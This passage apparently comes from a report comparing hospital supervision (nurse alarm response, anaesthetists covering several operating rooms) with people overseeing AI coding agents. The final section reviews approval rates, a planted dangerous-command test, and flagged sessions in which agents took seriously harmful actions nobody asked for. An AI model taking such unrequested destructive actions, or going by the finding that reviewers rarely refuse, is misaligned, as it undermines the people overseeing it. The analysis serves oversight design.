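The modelled response times rise steadily with the number of alarms, as expected from alarm fatigue, but the observed times are less regular. After 80 or more nonactionable alarms, nurses answered half of the next alarms within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than in the quieter periods, but left a quarter unanswered for almost an hour or longer. They seem to have neglected some alarms for a very long time without becoming slower in general.

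The 2015 sample was also too small to adjust for how busy each nurse was or how ill each child was. On a busy afternoon, restless children may set off more alarms while their nurses have less time to answer. Alarm counts and response times would then rise together even if neither caused the other.

In a larger study, the team could make such adjustments. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarises the results for 38 nurses and 100 children on a medical unit. The researchers filmed 551 hours of care and recorded 11,745 alarms, of which only 50 were actionable. This time, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours had no detectable effect on response time, although several other factors did.

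| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 | Nurse with two or more | 10.6 |
| Nurse with under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse with a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child under the complex care service | 5.3 | Other children | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarm had needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm had | 10.7 |
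| Family absent | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

Response times also grew by about 15 per cent with each hour of a nurse's shift, which is enough to double them in five hours.

A difference in alarm rates probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. The children in the 2017 study had about 21 alarms an hour, and those in the 2015 study had about 18, excluding one child who had 1,430 alarms in five hours. The 2017 result deserves more weight because the study was larger and accounted for several influences at once. But it covered a medical unit, while the clearest pattern in the 2015 table comes from intensive care, so that pattern still needs to be tested in a larger study.

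### The number of patients per nurse

The figures most relevant to deciding how many agents a person should supervise are the response times of 3.5 minutes for nurses with one patient and 10.6 minutes for nurses with two or more. The threefold difference is consistent with queueing, since a nurse with one patient is never busy with another. However, the second group combines nurses with different numbers of patients, so the figures can't be used to work out how quickly performance falls as patients are added.

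The results also do not establish that giving every nurse one patient would cut response times to 3.5 minutes, because the hospital did not assign patients at random. Staff probably gave the children they worried about most their own nurse, and a nurse who is worried about a child will respond quickly whatever the ratio. The researchers adjusted for some differences between children, but a nurse's level of worry is hard to record.

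### Desensitisation or sensible sorting

In *Alarm fatigue in the ward*, Kristensen, Edworthy and Özcan (2016) object that researchers infer alarm fatigue from missed responses without finding out what the staff were thinking. They distinguish between two things the term covers, hearing and understanding an alarm but deciding that it is probably false, and not noticing it at all.

Even an investigation may not be able to tell whether staff failed to notice an alarm or heard it and dismissed it. Drew and colleagues recount a death that came to public attention in 2010, in which several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before a patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue, but people also forget alarms they heard and dismissed.

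If constant alarms desensitise nurses, they should respond more slowly to important alarms as well as trivial ones. If nurses are instead sorting alarms by likely importance, they should still answer the important ones quickly and pay more attention to a patient whose earlier alarm was real.

The 2017 study's results are consistent with sorting on both points. Nurses responded to lethal rhythms in 1.2 minutes, and about twice as fast to children who had already needed help. Bonafide and colleagues had predicted the second result in their 2015 paper but had too few such cases to check it. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Bonafide told HealthDay, in *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017), "Their intuition was correct."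 Sowan and Reed were less impressed, calling the overall response times "astonishing" in a commentary quoted by Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*.

The 2017 study probably defined actionable alarms much as the 2015 study did. If so, the figure of under a minute needs some caution, because the definition could explain some of the link between an alarm's importance and how quickly nurses respond. A nurse who arrives quickly may find a child who needs oxygen and give it, which makes the alarm actionable. A nurse who arrives ten minutes later may find that the child has recovered, and reviewers may then call the same alarm nonactionable.

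Sorting can also explain the 2015 result. The researchers counted earlier alarms from the same child, and a nurse who has checked on a child several times and found nothing wrong has good reason to expect nothing wrong the next time. A study could distinguish the two explanations by testing whether nonactionable alarms from one child slow the response to a different child. Desensitisation would slow that response, while sorting would have little effect on it.

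### Newborns and emergency departments

For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (2017), Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten premature infants in a Dutch hospital for a combined 99 days. The monitors and ventilators gave 5,967 alarms in the most serious category. When an alarm sounded with no nurse in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds only 26 per cent of the time.

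Most low-oxygen alarms stopped before a nurse could have arrived. The typical one lasted ten seconds, and nurses who responded took a median of 56 seconds to get there. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026) reports similarly short alarms in a newborn unit in Kenya, where 87 per cent of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. The Dutch nurses also carried devices that displayed the alarms, and most said that they checked other information before deciding whether to go. The cameras recorded whether they went but not these checks.

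The infants' conditions seem to have affected nurses' responses more than the number of alarms did. Joshi and colleagues' figures for each infant imply that nurses outside the room responded within 90 seconds to about 10 per cent of alarms from the infant with the fewest (75). They responded to nearly half of those from an infant with a serious infection (517 alarms), and to about 17 per cent of those from the infant with the most (1,573), who had a chronic lung disease. This is what we would expect if nurses were sorting alarms, but ten infants are too few to rule out an effect of the number of alarms, and these totals leave out alarms from the second infant each nurse usually had.

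Two other results fit less well with the idea that nurses were sorting alarms. The odds of a response to a ventilator alarm were about a third of those for a low-oxygen alarm, although ventilator alarms included disconnected breathing circuits and problems with the breathing tube. Nurses may have been waiting to see whether the infant's oxygen level fell, which would avoid many pointless trips but lose time when the tube had come out. An alarm that lasted a minute longer had only about one and a half times the odds of a response, which would raise a 26 per cent chance to about 35 per cent. That is a small increase if nurses were ignoring alarms mainly because they expected them to stop.

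*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments and recorded how long staff took to confirm each one. The median was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones. When the number of alarms rose by 128 an hour, roughly double the usual load in the two busier departments, staff took one second longer to confirm the most severe alarms and about 27 seconds longer to confirm the others.

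The difference is smaller in relative terms than in seconds, because severe alarms had shorter delays to begin with. As a share of the median, the delay grew by 9 per cent for severe alarms and 20 per cent for the rest, so staff only partly protected the severe alarms when they were busy. Johansson and colleagues could not tell true alarms from false ones, and pressing a button to confirm an alarm does not show that anyone helped the patient.

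Their interviews with 20 staff members suggest another reason for missed alarms. Nobody was assigned to watch the central screens, and nearly everyone interviewed thought the whole team was responsible for alarms. One doctor said that when the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the doctor may each assume that the alarm is the other's responsibility. Engineers who share a pool of agents also risk each assuming that someone else is responsible for an alarm.

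### Experience, tiredness and long-term exposure

The films give more support to sorting than to desensitisation over a couple of hours. They don't show whether years of alarms desensitise nurses. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes Bonafide and colleagues' conclusion that chronic alarm fatigue may matter more than recent exposure. Their evidence includes slower responses from nurses with at least a year's experience. But experienced nurses may be slower because they are better at recognising alarms that can wait. If so, they should be slower only for nonactionable alarms, and 50 actionable alarms are too few to check this.

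Nurses may respond more slowly later in a shift because they are tired, or because they have learned which of their patients have unreliable sensors. Comparing response times before and after a break could help distinguish these explanations, because a break should reduce tiredness without making nurses forget what they have learned.

Public summaries tend to skip these distinctions. AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), on a US government patient-safety site, reports that under 1 per cent of alarms were actionable and concludes that hospitals need to address alarm fatigue. This is a good reason to reduce pointless alarms, but a figure about monitors is not evidence that nurses were fatigued. Trials that cut the number of alarms and then measure nurses' responses can test the connection more directly.

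To sort alarms or requests by urgency, people also need information that distinguishes them. The nurses knew their patients, and San Francisco's monitors used three beeps for a crisis and one for an advisory. Ruth had much less information at the online shop, where the refund agent's request looked like nine others that were harmless.

### Harm that is too rare to film

HealthDay reported that slow responses had not endangered any of the 100 children in the 2017 study. With a sample that small, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or 300 children a year in a hospital that monitors 10,000 annually.

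Filming for longer would add evidence only slowly. The 551 hours of video contained 50 actionable alarms. If nurses responded disastrously late to one actionable alarm in a thousand, researchers would have to film for about 11,000 hours to expect a single example. Joshi and colleagues cite a cost of more than $300 to record and analyse each hour of video, so 11,000 hours would cost over $3 million. They kept their own costs down by using a small computer that took one picture every five seconds.

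Some harm would not appear on film, however long the cameras ran. Joshi and colleagues point to research on very premature infants that linked spells of low oxygen lasting over a minute to death or disability at 18 months. An infant could look well a few minutes after a late response and still have been harmed by it. Faulty code can also cause damage long after a supervisor approves it, but developers can trace the damage back to the approval.

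### Asking nurses about alarm fatigue

Most recent research uses questionnaires, which are much cheaper than cameras. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 articles, included regardless of quality. Nurses reported headaches, exhaustion and anxiety, and in one article 93 per cent said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. Although nurses are the best source on whether alarms give them headaches, they can't reliably report how many alarms they fail to notice. Surveys of people who oversee AI agents have the same problem.

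It is also unclear what the questionnaires measure. Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, note that no measure of alarm fatigue has become an accepted standard. They gave a nine-item German questionnaire to nurses in Munich, and the 59 who completed it scored 49 per cent of the maximum on average. Five items concern effects on the nurse, such as poorer concentration, and four concern the ward, such as whether colleagues respond quickly and whether staff regularly adjust alarm limits. A rested nurse on a badly run ward could therefore score as fairly fatigued. The four ward items also had low internal consistency, with a reliability of 0.53, while researchers usually want at least 0.70.

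Scores did not differ significantly between nurses with more than a year in intensive care and those with a year or less. Only six nurses were in the less experienced group, so the study could have detected only a very large difference, and its result is little evidence against chronic alarm fatigue.

*Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) provides only weak evidence of a link between the two. Likos and Tanrıkulu surveyed 175 nurses in children's and newborn intensive care units in Türkiye. Nurses with higher alarm fatigue scores gave somewhat more weight to staff shortages, poor communication and lack of equipment as reasons for missed care. The correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.27, so alarm fatigue accounted for only 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in these answers. They did not report a correlation between alarm fatigue and the amount of care that nurses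 missed. General unhappiness at work could produce correlations of this size if unhappy nurses complain more about both alarms and staffing.

The measure of missed care had problems too. The task that the largest number of nurses said they never did was helping a child to walk three times a day, followed by helping with the toilet within five minutes. Three quarters of these nurses looked after newborn babies, who cannot walk or use a toilet.

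A better test would compare each nurse's questionnaire score with the same nurse's filmed response times. Joshi and colleagues used both a questionnaire and a camera, but the questionnaire was anonymous, so they could not match the answers to the nurses on film.

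## Hospital records of anaesthetists covering several operating rooms

The films of nurses covered too few patients to show whether more patients die when one person is responsible for many of them. Anaesthesia records cover hundreds of thousands of operations and include the times when each patient went under anaesthesia and woke up, so researchers can work out how often several patients needed a supervisor at the same moment.

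In the most common American arrangement, a nurse anaesthetist or a trainee doctor stays with the patient for the whole operation. A fully trained anaesthetist (an "anesthesiologist" in American usage) supervises up to four rooms at once and goes to each for the most demanding parts. Like a coding agent between approval gates, a room can run for a long time without the supervisor and then need the supervisor at a particular moment. But the trained professional in the room can start treating a problem before the supervisor arrives.

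### A year of records from 24 rooms

To bill Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, a supervising anaesthetist must personally take part in the most demanding parts of each anaesthetic. These include induction, when the patient loses consciousness, and emergence, when the patient wakes. Epstein and Dexter (2012), in *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions*, calculated how often a hospital that followed this rule would run out of anaesthetists. They used 15,656 records from one year in 24 operating rooms in Philadelphia. Their definitions of a critical moment included these:

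| Critical moment | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Induction of general anaesthesia | Patient enters the room | 3 minutes after the breathing tube goes in |
| Turning the patient face down | 3 minutes before the turn | 5 minutes after it |
| First cut after a spinal or nerve block | At the cut | 2 minutes later |
| Emergence | Breathing tube comes out | 3 minutes later |
| Low oxygen | After 2 minutes below 90% saturation | Oxygen recovers |
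| Very low blood pressure | After 10 minutes below 70 (upper reading) | Pressure recovers |

A supervision lapse was a period of at least five minutes in which patients at a critical moment outnumbered anaesthetists. If each anaesthetist covers two rooms, 24 rooms need 12 anaesthetists, and a lapse requires 13 patients to be at a critical moment at once. If each covers three, the same 24 rooms need only eight anaesthetists, and nine such patients are enough.

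Epstein and Dexter deliberately chose definitions that would undercount lapses. They did not count overlaps shorter than five minutes. They also did not count a blood pressure of 220/140 that lasted 20 minutes in a one-hour operation, although somebody would almost certainly call the supervisor about it. They left out false alarms, such as those from a loose electrode, which can also bring a supervisor to the room. They assumed that any free anaesthetist could step into any room and do as well as a colleague who already knew the patient.

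Even so, the hospital would have had at least one lapse on 35 per cent of days with two rooms per anaesthetist, and on 99 per cent of days with three.

### Plenty of time on average

The hospital's average load does not show this. The hospital did about 62 operations a day. If each needed a supervisor for half an hour, which is roughly what the definitions imply, supervision took 31 hours a day in total. That is 2.6 hours each for 12 anaesthetists, or 3.9 hours each for eight, which is 39 per cent of a ten-hour day. Drone operators' performance suffered only when they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, so a manager could easily conclude that eight anaesthetists would be enough.

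But the first patients of the day all arrived at about the same time. Some rooms opened at 6:30 and others at 7:30, and on at least 96 per cent of days the largest number of simultaneous critical moments came at or before eight o'clock. The first patients took 22 minutes on average from entering the room until the surgical team could begin preparing them. If two were ready together and nobody else was free, the second would wait about that long. Like the broken database at the online shop, the timetable made many demands for attention arrive at once, though here everybody knew when they would come.

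Paoletti and Marty (2007) had predicted the morning peak by simulating suites of 2 to 18 operating rooms with data from several French hospitals. With one anaesthetist for two rooms, the chance of at least one lapse in a day was 87 per cent if all the operations were short, which meant more inductions, and 40 per cent if all were long. With five anaesthetists for ten rooms, the chances were 74 and 12 per cent. Sharing anaesthetists across more rooms therefore helped much more when each room needed them less often.

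Paoletti and Marty also tried adding a "floater", an anaesthetist with no assigned rooms who goes where needed, and the risk fell sharply. From their results, Epstein and Dexter estimated that 12 anaesthetists and one floater in a 24-room suite would have lapses on 12 per cent of days. In the Philadelphia records, it took about 14 anaesthetists to reach that level. Two floaters would thus have increased the staff by a sixth and cut days with a lapse by about two thirds.

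### Staggered starts and lunch breaks

A hospital can also stagger the first operations, or bring in extra anaesthetists for the first hour and then release them for research or administration. Epstein and Dexter estimated the benefit by leaving out all critical moments up to eight o'clock and counting the remaining lapses.

| Days with at least one lapse | Two rooms each | Three rooms each |
|---|---|---|
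| Whole day | 35% | 99% |
| After 8 a.m., ignoring staff breaks | 0% | 14% |
| After 8 a.m., counting staff breaks | 2% | 62% |

The 14 per cent figure is probably too optimistic for staggered starts. Epstein and Dexter left the early inductions out of their calculation, but staggering would move some of them past eight o'clock, when they would still need a supervisor. The calculation fits the extra morning staff better.

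Breaks make such a difference because somebody has to take over each room while its nurse anaesthetist has lunch. Epstein and Dexter concluded that a hospital that went from two rooms per anaesthetist to three would need more nurse anaesthetists to cover breaks, which would offset the saving on anaesthetists. In a team of two engineers supervising AI agents, when one takes a lunch break, the other has twice as many agents to supervise.

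Staggering only helps with predictable peaks, such as when a company starts all its agents at nine o'clock. A floater also helps with unpredictable ones, such as those caused by a database failure.

### Can the patient wait?

Abouleish and Stead (2012) objected strongly to the paper in a letter to the journal. They argued that Epstein and Dexter had calculated what might happen without observing what anyone did, and so had found "overlaps" rather than lapses. Sometimes a case waits until an anaesthetist is free, and an anaesthetist who is elsewhere can direct the first treatment of a problem by talking to the person in the room.

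In a second letter, officers of the American Society of Anesthesiologists distinguished two situations that Epstein and Dexter had called lapses. Starting an induction a few minutes late leaves the room idle and may annoy the surgeon, whereas an anaesthetist's absence while a patient is deteriorating endangers the patient.

The records suggest that most of the lapses were harmless. Prolonged abnormal readings made up only about 15 per cent of critical minutes, and in their reply Epstein and Dexter described the result as waiting. But a harmless wait in one room can still be linked to danger in another, because an anaesthetist cannot leave in the middle of an induction. If all of them are busy with inductions, a patient who suddenly deteriorates also has to wait. Someone supervising AI agents has less of this problem, because they can usually drop a half-read request to deal with an urgent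 alert.

Some of Epstein and Dexter's colleagues thought a supervisor didn't need to be in the room for straightforward inductions if the nurse anaesthetist was experienced and the supervisor was immediately available. The society's officers dismissed this as hearsay that did not reflect the standard of care in the United States, although they too thought the paper's definitions of critical moments were too broad. The rules vary between countries. The number of lapses therefore depends partly on a judgement about which moments need a supervisor. Companies make a similar judgement when they decide where to put approval gates.

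### What happened to start times and output

Chen, Gabriel and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Anesthesia Staffing Ratio on First-Case Surgical Start Time*, looked at when the day's first operations began at a Boston teaching hospital. They counted an induction as on time if staff finished it within 20 minutes of the patient entering the room, or 35 minutes for heart and brain surgery. Inductions were on time in 67 per cent of cases when anaesthetists worked alone, 56 per cent when they supervised one room, and 57 per cent when they supervised two.

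Delays were more common when anaesthetists had someone to supervise, but on average they were no more common when anaesthetists had two rooms instead of one. One likely reason is that the hospital often gave new trainees a supervisor to themselves for their first two months, which would slow down the one-room group. In heart surgery, however, 28 per cent of inductions (11 of 39) were on time when the anaesthetist had two rooms, compared with 57 per cent when the anaesthetist had one.

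These results are compatible with Epstein and Dexter's. If the hospital runs out of anaesthetists on 35 per cent of days and each lapse delays one of 24 first operations, lapses would delay only about 1.5 per cent of first operations. An average over thousands of cases would hardly change.

Anaesthetists also have some control over who waits. In *Patient, personnel, induction factors that affect OR start times*, Mathias (2019) summarises a study of 15,823 cases. In 70 per cent of them, the anaesthetist had several first patients and could choose which to induce first. Sicker patients tended to go later, which reduces the others' wait if sicker patients take longer. But male surgeons' patients went first 47 per cent of the time and female surgeons' patients 44 per cent, so the choice may not have been purely clinical.

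Covering more rooms at once may also get less extra work done than managers expect. In *Double trouble with double-booking* (2022), Pandit, Ramachandran and Pandit examined a similar practice, in which one senior surgeon moves between two operating theatres while junior surgeons do the less critical parts of each operation. They compared the results of three studies of this practice with what two ordinary theatres would have achieved.

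| Operations completed | One ordinary theatre | Two ordinary theatres | One senior surgeon across two theatres |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Second study | 7 | 14 | 8 |
| Third study | 4 | 8 | 5 |

The senior surgeon performed one or two more operations than in a single theatre, but the two theatres together handled between 17 and 43 per cent fewer than they would have with a surgeon each. Whether this is a gain depends on whether surgeons or theatres are scarcer. The same applies to engineers supervising agents, and the agents are usually much cheaper than the engineers.

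### Deaths and complications

*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of harm to patients. It covered major inpatient operations other than heart surgery at 23 American hospitals between 2010 and 2017. For each operation, the researchers used the anaesthetist's sign-in and sign-out times to calculate how many operations that anaesthetist was covering on average.

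They then used propensity-score matching. This method estimates how likely each patient was to have an anaesthetist with a given span, based on the patient's health, the operation and the hospital, and compares patients with similar likelihoods. After matching, 578,815 patients remained. The main comparison excluded the 48,555 whose anaesthetist had only one operation to cover.

| Operations covered, on average | Patients | Died within 30 days or had a major complication |
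|---|---|---|
| More than 1, up to 2 | 247,057 | 5.06% |
| More than 2, up to 3 | 216,193 | 5.25% |
| More than 3, up to 4 | 67,010 | 5.75% |

Both increases over the first group are statistically significant. If the wider span caused the whole difference, about one patient in 530 came to harm because the anaesthetist covered two to three operations instead of one to two, and one in 145 because the anaesthetist covered three to four. The increase from the second group to the third is the larger step, and 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* reports that it was also significant. We would expect queueing to make harm rise more steeply as the span widens, but three averages are too few to establish the shape of the curve.

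The study did not assign patients at random, and matching can balance only what the records contain, so bias could remain in either direction. Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *Surgery risks go up depending upon the anesthesiologist’s workload* that anaesthetists have long thought four rooms should be "reserved for situations where we think it's safe". If hospitals follow this advice, the patients in the last group were healthier than their records showed, and the study understates the harm. But a hospital that is short of anaesthetists on a given day may also be short of ward nurses. If the nurse shortage causes some of the complications, the study overstates the harm. Either bias could matter, because the difference is only 0.7 percentage points.

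The outcome was also broad, combining deaths with heart, lung, digestive, urinary, bleeding and infectious complications, which the researchers identified from discharge codes. An anaesthetist's absence could quite directly make a heart or lung complication more likely, but its connection with an infection is looser. The case for a causal effect would be stronger if the increase came mainly from the complications that anaesthetists most influence.

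More fundamentally, the study measured average span, not simultaneous demand, so an anaesthetist with three quiet rooms counts the same as one with three inductions at once. Researchers could combine the two approaches by checking whether complications were more common among patients whose critical moments coincided with another patient's. If they were no more common, divided attention would be a less likely explanation for the difference.

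Two letters titled *Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio and Surgical Outcome* followed in 2023, one from Hermanides, Schober and Avis in Amsterdam and one from Niño, Raffán and Madrid in Bogotá. Kheterpal, Burns and Mashour replied. Kheterpal had already said that other researchers needed to replicate the finding, and no later study of comparable size seems to have done so. The results do not directly cover spans above four. The study also left out operations in which trainees did much of the work, so its results do not directly cover anaesthetists who mainly supervise trainees.

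### Studies that found no clear harm

Other studies have been more reassuring, but they could easily have missed an effect of this size. A study needs about 17,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 5.06 to 5.75 per cent.

In *The impact of an anesthesia residency teaching service on anesthesia-controlled time*, Lynch, Mongan and Hoefnagel (2024) compared 939 operations in which an anaesthetist worked alone with more than 14,000 in which one supervised two or three rooms. They found no clinically significant differences in deaths or in heart, lung and kidney complications. They mainly studied whether trainees slow operations down, so they did not separate two rooms from three. The anaesthetists who worked alone also had healthier patients, nearly all at a community hospital.

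*Towards National Surgical Surveillance in the UK* found no consistent relationship between hospitals' staffing levels of consultant anaesthetists and their surgical deaths. But a hospital's total staffing does not show how many rooms each anaesthetist was covering at once.

The most puzzling results come from *Trends in Quality of Anesthesia Care Associated with Changing Staffing Patterns* (Posner and Freund, 1999). Between 1992 and 1997, anaesthetists at the University of Washington's hospital took on more work, and the monthly average number of cases each supervised at once ranged from 1.6 to 2.2. In the busier months, patient injuries were less common, but critical incidents, meaning problems that could have injured a patient but did not, were more common. From the lowest level of productivity to the highest, injuries fell from 134 to 38 per 10,000 cases, while critical incidents rose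 from 36 to 92.

Those extremes each come from a single month, although the trends across all 72 months were statistically significant. Staff may have become better at catching problems before they caused harm. The figures depend on what staff chose to report, so they may also reflect a greater willingness to report near misses. The mix of staff also changed, with more nurse anaesthetists and fewer anaesthetists working alone. The study is some evidence against a large increase in harm when each anaesthetist covers around two rooms, but it provides no evidence about three or four.

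### Nurses, intensive care and long hours

Studies of ward nurses have produced results similar to those of Burns and colleagues. *Hospital nurse staffing and patient mortality, nurse burnout, and job dissatisfaction* found that, after adjustment for risk, surgical patients were more likely to die within 30 days in hospitals where each nurse had more patients. They were also more likely to die after a complication, which researchers call failure to rescue. Failure to rescue is a better measure of supervision than the number of complications, because it depends on whether somebody notices the problem and acts in time. Each additional patient per nurse was also associated with 23 per cent higher odds of burnout. If burnout makes nurses leave, those who remain have still more patients each. But hospitals with more nurses may also be better in other ways, a weakness this comparison shares with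 the one between anaesthetists.

Intensive care units can run out of beds as well as staff. A queueing model of one unit predicted the share of patients turned away over two years to within a percentage point. Refusals rose steeply once more than 80 to 85 per cent of the beds were in use.

More recent work on anaesthetists has been about cost and tiredness. *Larger anesthesia practitioner per operating room ratios are needed*, a 2024 review, concludes that keeping operating rooms from standing idle takes more anaesthesia staff than limiting the risk to patients does. A hospital that hires enough staff to start operations on time may therefore also make patients somewhat safer. Companies with AI agents have less reason to hire enough supervisors to prevent delays, because an agent that waits an hour for an answer costs them very little.

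Working long hours is a different kind of load from covering many rooms. ReachMD describes an analysis of 1.65 million operations, which found that 1.3 per cent of patients died in hospital when the operation began after the anaesthetist had worked at least 16 hours without a break, compared with 1.0 per cent otherwise. These figures are adjusted for other differences between the patients, but operations that start so late in a shift are more often emergencies, and the adjustment may not have removed all of that effect. The study's main outcome, which combined several kinds of harm, did not differ significantly. OR Manager reports that anaesthetists who worked more hours a week were not rated as better supervisors. Neither study counted how many rooms the anaesthetists were covering, so they cannot show whether a tired anaesthetist copes with two rooms but not four.

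## Usage records and surveys of people who oversee AI agents

Companies that sell AI agents record when an agent asked for permission, whether the user gave it and when the user stopped the agent. These records rarely show whether an approved action did any harm. Surveys can add how the work affects the people who oversee agents, but respondents can't report failures they didn't notice.

### How often people approve

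The most detailed figures concern Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, it asked users by default for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that automatic checks would replace most of these requests, gives a figure of 97 per cent. The share refused fell from 7 to 3 per cent. Users may have become more careless, or the agent may have become better at proposing acceptable actions.

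The rates also leave out requests that never reached a person. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone isn't enough to establish this. In an invented example, two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests and approve 970.

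| | Reliable agent, careful reviewer | Unreliable agent, careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that deserved refusal | 30 | 100 |
| Of these, refused | 30 | 14 |
| Harmless requests refused | 0 | 16 |
| Total approved | 970 | 970 |
| Bad requests approved | 0 | 86 |

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent shows them for approval, so they evidently do refuse some requests. But users can reject a safe plan because it isn't what they wanted. Once they have settled on a plan, the commands that carry it out should contain few surprises, so even a careful user might reject many plans but few commands.

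Researchers can't tell whether users approve requests carelessly or because the agents are reliable unless they know which requests should have been refused. Experts could judge a random sample of past requests without seeing how the users answered. If one request in a hundred should have been refused, they would have to judge 10,000 to find about 100 bad ones, so it would take less work to plant bad requests and count how many people refuse them. Records of how long each user took would also help, since a user who approves a long script within a second can't have read it.

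### One dangerous command

Anthropic funded a test in which a research firm recruited 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were in a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

This is much better evidence of careless approval than the 97 per cent figure. It probably overstates the problem in real work, because the testers were not using their own code and had nothing to lose if the command destroyed it. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

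Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is close to the experiment needed to test Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, although the testers began below the model's floor of 20 per cent. The decline fits the general idea that reviewers get worse with each review, but tiredness is only one possible reason. Another is that after 50 harmless requests, testers have learned to expect another harmless one, much as people searching for rare targets learn to expect nothing.

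Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures also come from different people. Testers who saw it after answering 50 requests may have been quick to click from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. Doing so would have dealt with this problem.

Anthropic used an AI model to regrade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database. With automatic checks, the figure was 2.4 per cent. Manual approval therefore does not reliably stop serious harm. But because the sessions had already been flagged, the 6.3 per cent figure does not show how often such actions occur in ordinary use. Users also chose their own settings,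 and some may have preferred manual approval for riskier work, which would make it look worse.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

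Anthropic concludes that experienced users have shifted from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but users who have turned off approval requests can no longer refuse them, so their interruptions may simply replace refusals. Determining whether experienced users correct the agent more or less often overall would require adding refusals and interruptions together.

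Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. Claude, the AI model behind the agent, sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14 per cent, the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves.

The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent this much may have trusted it more from the start. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much they changed.

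Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so the drop is more likely due to a better agent than to neglect. The approval rates lack outcome data of this kind. Even with such data, a large improvement in the agent could hide a small decline in the care people take.

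Short turns also help explain why most developers supervise only a few agents directly. In early 2026, the median turn in these records lasted about 45 seconds. If a user needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out formula gives two agents per person. Some agents ran unattended for much longer, and the 99.9th-percentile turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. A company that plans to have each person supervise many agents should measure how long its own agents run, because an average dominated by small jobs would be a poor guide to agents that run for hours.

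Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It found signs of human involvement in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on the most complex. One reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Another may be that experienced users, who approve less, take on more of the complex tasks. Claude made these classifications and could not see any checks a company carried out afterwards.

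Cursor, which makes another AI coding tool, reports that about 7 per cent of chats in its automatic review mode interrupt the user at least once. This is not comparable with Anthropic's 9 per cent, which counts people interrupting the agent. A low figure for Cursor means that the product seldom interrupts users, but does not measure how well they respond when it does.

### Time spent managing agents

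Anthropic's study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August agents worked six times as many hours as employees. This does not mean that each person supervised six agents. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that the agent hours include subagents, which take their instructions from other agents. Agents can also work overnight, whereas the human hours are counted as 40 a week for each employee.

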